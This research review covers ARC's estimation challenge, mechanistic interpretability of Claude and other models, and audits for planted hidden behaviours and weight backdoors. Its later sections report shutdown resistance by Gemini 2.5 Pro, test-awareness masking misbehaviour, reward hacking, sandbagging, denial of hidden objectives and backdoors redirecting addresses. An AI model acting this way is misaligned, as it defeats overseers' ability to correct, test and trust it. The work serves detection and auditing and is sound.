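The best methods in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, came to the same conclusion. One participant found that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at depth 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Errors in the estimated mean neither grew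 nor shrank as they passed through a layer, so they accumulated as each layer added its own.

A typical strong entry replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The method can therefore calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and only has to vary its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed, balanced set of directions and had a squared error about 2.7 times lower than plain sampling. It used the same directions for every network, so it exploited the architecture but not the particular weights.

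The published entries are not a representative sample. One entrant who published a method found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and nearly all of the 864 were undocumented. A final rescoring removed two leading entries with extraordinarily low errors. The entry that then led had a squared error about one-eighteenth that of plain sampling, but its author had not published the method. The method might be mechanistic, although the organisers' account of the best methods makes that less likely.

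Contestants improved mechanistic estimation. One team tracked a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, with some coefficients fitted to other random networks. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, this reduced the error at depth 32 by 77 per cent compared with ARC's third-order method, but the error was still about eight times that of a good fixed set of directions. Another participant compared a simpler analytic method with plain sampling at many widths and depths. The two methods did about equally well at width 256 and depth 32. At width 64, sampling was already better at a depth of 24, while at width 1,024 the analytic method did better up to a depth of about 48.

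This pattern supports Wu and colleagues' claim that the method works for sufficiently wide networks. It also helps explain the rule change for Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd set the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined an estimate from propagated covariances, weighted 0.75, with one from sampling, weighted 0.25. This helped because the two methods made different errors.

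The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods would win, at least at this depth. They do not refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist. Wu and colleagues also conjecture, more broadly, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, not just plain sampling. To support this, researchers would need a mechanistic method that also matches the estimates made from carefully spaced inputs.

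### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are nearly normal and high-order cumulants are small. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose a trained neuron computes the product of ten independent features, each +1 or −1. Any nine of the features are useless for predicting the neuron, so the relationship appears only in an eleventh-order cumulant, which involves the neuron and all ten features. Even at tenth order, 256 neurons have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, cumulants, too many for any computer to track.

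The advice would have to identify the few that matter. ARC proposes updating the advice after every training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated, because the structure might appear only after the network has carried out some computation on its weights.

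*Competing with sampling* reports a little progress on trained networks with two layers. Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by propagating means and covariances. Wu and colleagues themselves trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples to calculate the loss. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. For the 432-parameter AlgZoo network, there is still no mechanistic estimate as good as sampling.

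Another problem with language models is that nobody has a formula for the text people will type. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the input distribution from samples and then deducing how the model behaves on it. For instance, if an input is normally distributed with a known variance but an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and calculate the rest. ARC considers it safe to sample the inputs because the world hasn't been optimised to fool an evaluator, as the model may have been. But ARC has spent little time on the problem, and real text is far more complicated than a normal distribution.

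### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, explained in August why he had come back to lead the organisation. He thinks its plan depends mainly on two bets:

- every computational phenomenon has a good explanation;
- finding good explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is tractable.

Christiano considers the first bet very likely to succeed. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained the surprising regularities they found, and he sees networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind. His view is close to the no-coincidence conjecture. For example, a large language model solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate, and nobody can predict that rate without running the model. Christiano thinks there is still an explanation from which someone could calculate it.

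The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, now finds far more complicated ones, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find their explanations. He thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true.

The history of mathematics supports the second bet only weakly, because mathematicians choose which problems to work on and may favour those that look explainable. Training, by contrast, selects a network for its performance and does nothing to keep its workings simple. ARC's lack of a non-trivial worked example is also discouraging. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

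Even if both bets succeed, an outsider who receives only the finished weights may not benefit. Obfuscation could hide the structure of those weights, so the explanation could depend on a record of training. ARC thinks that building the explanation might take as much computation as training the model, roughly doubling the total. It considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, but only the developer could do the extra computation during training.

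Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know by some time between February and August 2027.

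## How much of a large language model has been explained?

ARC's estimates do not yet work for trained language models. Most researchers who study the models people use attempt the smaller task of working out how a model produces one behaviour or answer. They have explained some answers convincingly, but these explanations cover only a small part of any widely used model.

### The first circuits

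Early studies looked for the attention heads behind a single behaviour. In a 2022 article in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main way language models learn from their context. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so if "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, it predicts "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Another team traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found includes over two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained, as Leo Gao of OpenAI points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers found heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that pick out the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice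 question. Their description of these heads was only partly right when they changed the answer labels. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders later found that the faithfulness scores of such circuits depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

### A graph for one prompt

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model arrives at its next token. Each graph covers one prompt, which avoids much of the interference problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's four steps.

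The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

In an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, all of which the original got right without being very confident. The second step therefore corrects the replacement so that it gives exactly the original output, but only on one prompt. The researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.

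The third step is to calculate the effect of each active feature on every later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the connection between them, as in the earlier transcoder formula. Here the connection also includes paths through attention heads, so part of it comes from the weights alone and part depends on the prompt. The resulting graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens.

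Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the fourth step is pruning. An algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and removes the least influential. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, with a 20 per cent reduction in the share of behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

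Other groups have since implemented the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state. The graph contains both routes:

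    "Dallas"   →  Texas          →  say "Austin"
    "capital"  →  say a capital  →  say "Austin"
    "Dallas"   →  say "Austin"      (shortcut)

Each name here stands for a group of features. The graph describes the replacement, which might work differently from Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
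| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last test is the most convincing, because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the original model gave it. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, changing the state would not have changed the answer.

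These tests confirm the outline of the graph but not its details. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. They also compared the replacement model with the original more systematically, by making the same small changes in both. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged much more over several layers.

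### What the graphs leave out

By their own subjective estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Even in their successful examples, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one reason. An error node affects later features, but nobody can interpret it or trace what caused it. In one graph from the 18-layer model, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. Unusual text makes this worse. When the researchers asked Haiku to write malware, in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

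Fixed attention patterns hide other mechanisms. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the original graph shows that the second "Sally" came from the first, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting each attention score into a sum over pairs of features, much as VPD splits it into a sum over pairs of pieces. They found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and also to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts, so induction in this model involves more than matching identical tokens.

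Kamath and colleagues also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Features for "correct answer" were active on 1945, and certain attention heads attended to them. Moving those features to another option could change the letter Haiku chose. The earlier work on Chinchilla had identified heads that select the letter, and this study adds an account of the information such heads use.

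The extended method can explain why an attention head gave one token a high score, but this does not explain why the other tokens scored lower. Their scores also matter because the head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens. The method also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects it calculates through MLP layers may be accurate only close to the original prompt.

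A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph of active features leaves out the suppressed ones. The researchers found this suppression by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### Why one graph does not describe all inputs

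The active features, attention patterns and errors all change with the prompt. A graph for the Dallas prompt may therefore not apply to the Oakland prompt, and the researchers had to make a second graph to study it. Only about one in 130,000 of the transcoder's features is active on a typical token, and a graph can include only active features.

A description that is valid for all inputs would have to use the fixed connections between features. The transcoder provides these as virtual weights, but its 30 million features form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and interference makes many of the large weights meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues tried adjusting each weight according to how often the two features are active together:

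    adjusted weight from i to j = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations, and E is an average over sample text. After this adjustment, many more of the strongest connections made sense. But like the effectiveness filter, it misses connections that matter only on text outside the sample. It also misses connections through which one feature keeps another switched off, because the two features are never active together.

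The researchers had more success with a narrow task, adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible sums, and could interpret most of the connections between them. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that it ends in 5, which together produce 95.

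Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the explanation is good but incomplete. It applies to every sum of this form, but there are only 10,000 of them, so the researchers could also run them all. They used those runs to label the features and found that some of their earlier labels, based on ordinary text, were wrong. For example, they had thought that a feature for "6 + 9" detected any sum ending in 5.

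### Newer work on frontier models

Most of the recent work on the largest models reads activations. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. To build it, they measured how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

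    J      = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)
    scores = softmax(U × norm(J × activation))

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens can read, the model still produced fluent text but had trouble with complex reasoning.

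The lens summarises what the model is representing but does not describe how the model computed it. Most of the model's features lie outside the part that the lens can read. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. The researchers compared the lens's directions with the model's weights and found that these directions connect to more of the weights than other directions do. This is a general fact about the network and does not identify a particular algorithm.

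RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, lists two other results from 2026. In April, Anthropic researchers reported representations of emotions in Sonnet 4.5 that influence its outputs. In May, they described natural language autoencoders, for which they trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. A shorter Anthropic note that month came closer to studying weights. It used features' connections to later parts of the model to predict which features can change the model's behaviour.

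Some investigations of frontier models need even less access. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a task. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told the model that shutdown came first, it always complied.

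Nanda also describes a case from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about real use, then subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. This suggests that the original result was misleading, although subtracting the vector might also have made the model behave worse for other reasons.

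| Work | Model | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Activations on one prompt, with connections partly from weights |
| Awareness of tests, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activations |
| Resistance to shutdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written reasoning and behaviour |
| Emotion concepts, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activations |
| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | Claude | Activations |
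| Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activations, using average effects on later layers |

By contrast, researchers have tested VPD, which splits up the weights themselves, only on much smaller models.

### What remains unsolved

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They write that the field still has "considerable distance to cover" and list open problems at every step. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods reconstruct activations with errors, take a lot of compute to train for large models, and split up activations instead of the mechanisms that produce them. Researchers also need better ways to tell a correct description from one that only looks plausible, and to turn descriptions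 into useful predictions or better control of a model.

Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and developers of parameter decomposition helped write the review, so people who later disagreed about the field's aims had already agreed on much of what was missing.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now prefers problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries simple methods first, including some that don't use the model's internals. Nanda's main reasons are that ambitious interpretability work has made disappointing progress and that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that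 matter today, which often involve large models acting over many steps.

Much of the team's evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which it studied for most of 2024. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team made the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately but could not tell whether this improvement was useful. It then tried them on specific tasks. Classifiers based on a few interpretable features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's expectations. Nanda concluded in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

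The team suspects that networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. If so, researchers could learn a lot from the clear part and still be far from a complete description. The team's failures are good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence against reading weights, which these experiments did not test. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed, and wants some researchers to continue it.

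AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rested on a flawed assumption. The Dallas experiment did provide some insight, but success on one prompt is weak evidence that complete understanding is possible.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Gao replied within days, giving two reasons for wanting full understanding. The first is that two explanations of a model's behaviour can be hard to tell apart from outside, for instance when a model may be hiding its real aims. He compares black-box experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. The second is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and engineers who know why a safety method works are more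 likely to know when it will stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the GPT-2 circuit with circuits from OpenAI's sparse models. The heads in the GPT-2 circuit contain more than 1,500 attention channels, while the sparse models' circuits explain roughly similar behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits, and other researchers have found that circuits in sparse models can be misleading. Gao accepts that the comparison is imperfect, and says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise for an explanation. He takes this as a reason to aim for better scores, and suggests a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 as an intermediate goal.

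*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* emphasises discovery, because training can produce mechanisms that nobody expects, and a researcher who tests only familiar ideas may never think of the right one. For example, the paper studies a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Features related to those flaws were active in every conversation, even where they were irrelevant. But the paper warns that its current method would probably miss important safety problems, so finding nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

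Sharkey has pursued full reverse engineering by helping to develop methods that decompose parameters instead of activations. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues more generally that the information researchers need is available because they have complete access to a model's weights and activations. This is true, but it does not show that they can extract the information in a reasonable time.

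A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that any person could fully understand a large model, because it contains so much detail about the world. A person who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Models can also compensate for damage, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in Haiku, where they had to alter more than twice as many heads when the others were free to adjust. Christiano's approach avoids the first objection, because it does not require a human to understand the explanation.

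Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler methods may stop working when developers rely on them. If they train a model to remove a warning sign, the model may learn to hide the sign while continuing the behaviour. Somebody who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly. The commenter thought this goal was worth pursuing even if it took ten years and a great deal of work by AI systems.

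## Do the weights reveal in practice what testing misses?

To measure whether access to a model's internals helps, researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask somebody else to find it. In most of these experiments, questioning the model has worked at least as well as looking inside it. But most of the tools for looking inside examined activations rather than weights, so the results are weaker evidence about reading weights.

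### Looking for a planted behaviour

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, ten black-box and white-box methods failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, according to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

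People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

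With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, at 58.0 per cent, was also black-box. It used another language model to write many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools scored 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One had the target write the user's next message, and the other supplied the opening words of its answer.

All five white-box tools read or altered activations, and none read weights. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent because the model often confessed to faults it did not have.

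White-box tools found some behaviours that chat missed. In a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Black-box methods that supplied the start of the model's reply revealed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of three settings. White-box methods usually helped, but less than these did. The paper offers one reason why activations can be uninformative. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the secret may not appear in its activations even though it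 is still in the weights.

### When a model's explanations are false

Questioning a model should work less well when it explains itself misleadingly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation.

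An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model and predicted others. Its accuracy depended on what else it received:

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected a decision. Gradients depend on the weights as well as the activations, but each estimate applies to only one input. A simpler gradient method also improved the predictions, but by less. The other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools detected which facts were present rather than which ones the rule used.

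The way researchers train the test models may also affect these comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method. The logit lens, a white-box tool, tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule the more that model's general abilities recovered. Some poor results for white-box tools may therefore come from damaged test models.

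### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of weights from the other. If a matrix changes from W₀ to W₁, then for any activation x

    W₁x = W₀x + ΔWx,   where ΔW = W₁ − W₀

The last term is exactly what the change to this matrix adds to its output for that x. ΔW leaves out everything the model had already learned, so a reader can concentrate on the new training, as a programmer reviewing an update reads only the changed lines. The change is often simple, too. A LoRA adapter, for instance, changes each matrix by a product of two thin matrices, so the change has low rank. But ΔW alone does not determine the new behaviour, because x depends on the rest of the model.

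*Watch the Weights* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to such differences. The strongest directions indicate what fine-tuning taught the model. A monitor then checks how closely activations match those directions while the model runs.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested something close to the hypothetical ten-token trigger phrase. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code that contacts web addresses. In some versions, a secret phrase made the model replace the ending ".test" in an address with ".invalid". In a real attack, changing the address could send data to the attacker.

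A script summarised each weight difference on one page without running any text through the model. Part of the page came from this calculation, where e is the embedding of a token such as "test" and E is the unembedding matrix:

    change = (last MLP after fine-tuning)(e) − (last MLP before)(e)
    scores = E × change

The script also applied the model's final scaling factors. In one backdoored model, "invalid" scored nine standard deviations above the average token at "test", and it was not among the most strongly raised tokens there in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. The calculation can therefore reveal what a backdoor does without needing the trigger. The result is readable because its rows and columns are tokens, as in the transformer with no layers.

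A language model read the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, those rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoored model caught. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the replacement, the language model flagged none of the 47, so its success depended on those rows.

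But a black-box test that needed little compute did slightly better. The tester ran each model on six ordinary tasks, before and after fine-tuning, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. The same reader flagged 46 of the 47 from this list, although the tester did not know the trigger phrase. The backdoor had presumably made ".invalid" a little more likely even without that phrase.

| Evidence given to the reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
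|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Outputs on six ordinary tasks | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

A short rule-based script that read the weight page did about as well as the language model, so the success probably came more from the calculation than from the language model. The method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it. The method also requires an earlier version that somebody already trusts, which does not exist for a model trained from scratch.

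### Models that describe their own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced another approach, which trains a model to describe its own weight changes. According to Shenoy and colleagues, it worked for narrow, known behaviours but did not generalise to unfamiliar kinds.

Their own version starts with hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They train a single adapter that makes every copy describe its behaviour when asked, then add the adapter to a model whose behaviour is unknown. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this tool, 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best earlier white-box tool.

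This method requires access to the weights because the auditor adds an adapter to them, but the auditor does not examine them. On a replica of the model from the Marks game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the underlying objective. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the method missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead.

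### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

People can learn something about a network from its weights without working out its algorithm. In 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues showed that statistics of the weights were enough to predict the accuracy of small networks. To build such a predictor, researchers take many trained networks, summarise each one's weights with statistics such as averages and variances, and measure its accuracy by testing it. The predictor learns how the statistics relate to accuracy and can then estimate a new network's accuracy without running it. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, report that the predictions had an R² of at least 0.98.

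The weights can reveal what testing misses because training leaves measurable traces in them. For example, in an image network trained for only three updates, 99.1 per cent of the first-layer weights were still within the range of their random starting values. But these traces do not explain how a network works, and a relationship found in one collection of networks may not hold in others.

### Weight Oracles

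Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Each small transformer has one layer and sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The language model receives the rows of the weight matrices as special inputs, alongside a question in English.

The researchers first trained the reader to calculate a small transformer's output. When it had to calculate a whole MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45 per cent, a level it could reach without using the MLP weights. It reached 99 per cent on new transformers when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the remaining steps. It could therefore read the weights, but it could not combine the calculations by itself.

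They then trained a reader to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The training networks had harmless oddities but no backdoors. The researchers combined the answers into a suspicion score and tested it on backdoored networks. The results below give the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Backdoor | Formula based on attention-weight statistics | Language model |
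|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger in first position, weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 |

On the weakly trained backdoors, the total size of the weights scored 0.60, better than this formula but worse than the language model. In a separate test on the first kind of backdoor, the reader scored 0.93. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones.

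The detector's overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when its training started from the reader that could calculate outputs. This suggests that the detector relied more on statistical signs of a backdoor than on following the network's computation. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same networks would do as well. They also note that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical for networks with more than a few million parameters.

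### Weights as plain text

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could read weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, and it named the game without using tools or being able to run the network. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of their other experiments rest on only three or four correct answers.

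Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the game test at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each gave the right answer in 12 of 12 trials, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights, so they had been using the weights.

However, the task was easier than it sounds, because the prompt labelled each input with a board position and a kind of object. The first-layer weights therefore formed something close to a picture of the game. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) produced a recognisable heatmap of them with three lines of code.

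Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on games that were not in the original experiment. Astra found where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For Whac-A-Mole, it located all nine holes and named the game, but concluded that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit it.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found a similar limit in Claude Opus 5.5, using image networks with about 125,000 parameters. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures, and correctly found two groups of outputs. After the researcher reordered the outputs, Claude still found the groups but labelled the outputs in the standard order, so all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image network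 with 99.57 per cent accuracy for an animal-photo classifier, and called the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were run only once, and Claude had no calculator.

The Turing Institute team also tested whether reading could find poisoned language models. In each trial, Astra compared the weights of two models and had to say which was malicious:

| Malicious model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
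| 190 million parameters, poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| 190 million parameters, poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time. Astra never identified a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Even in the first test, it made its ten correct choices for the wrong reason. It noticed that the poisoned model had trained embeddings for some rare tokens and assumed those tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish that the model had learned to produce.

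*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, also concludes that the ability is at an early stage.

### What an opaque reader can establish

A reader that correctly flags a backdoored network predicts one of its properties without describing the mechanism or proving anything about all inputs. The model that calculated a network's outputs with 99 per cent accuracy did not make that network easier to understand either. It needed five passes through 3 billion parameters to imitate one pass through 2,000, so running the small network would have taken far less computation.

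A method that looks for backdoors in a network's weights also has to be tested before it can be trusted. Researchers try it on networks whose backdoors they already know, so they sample networks instead of inputs. The results give little evidence about whether the method would find a kind of backdoor that the tests didn't include, and a designer could hide one with cryptography.

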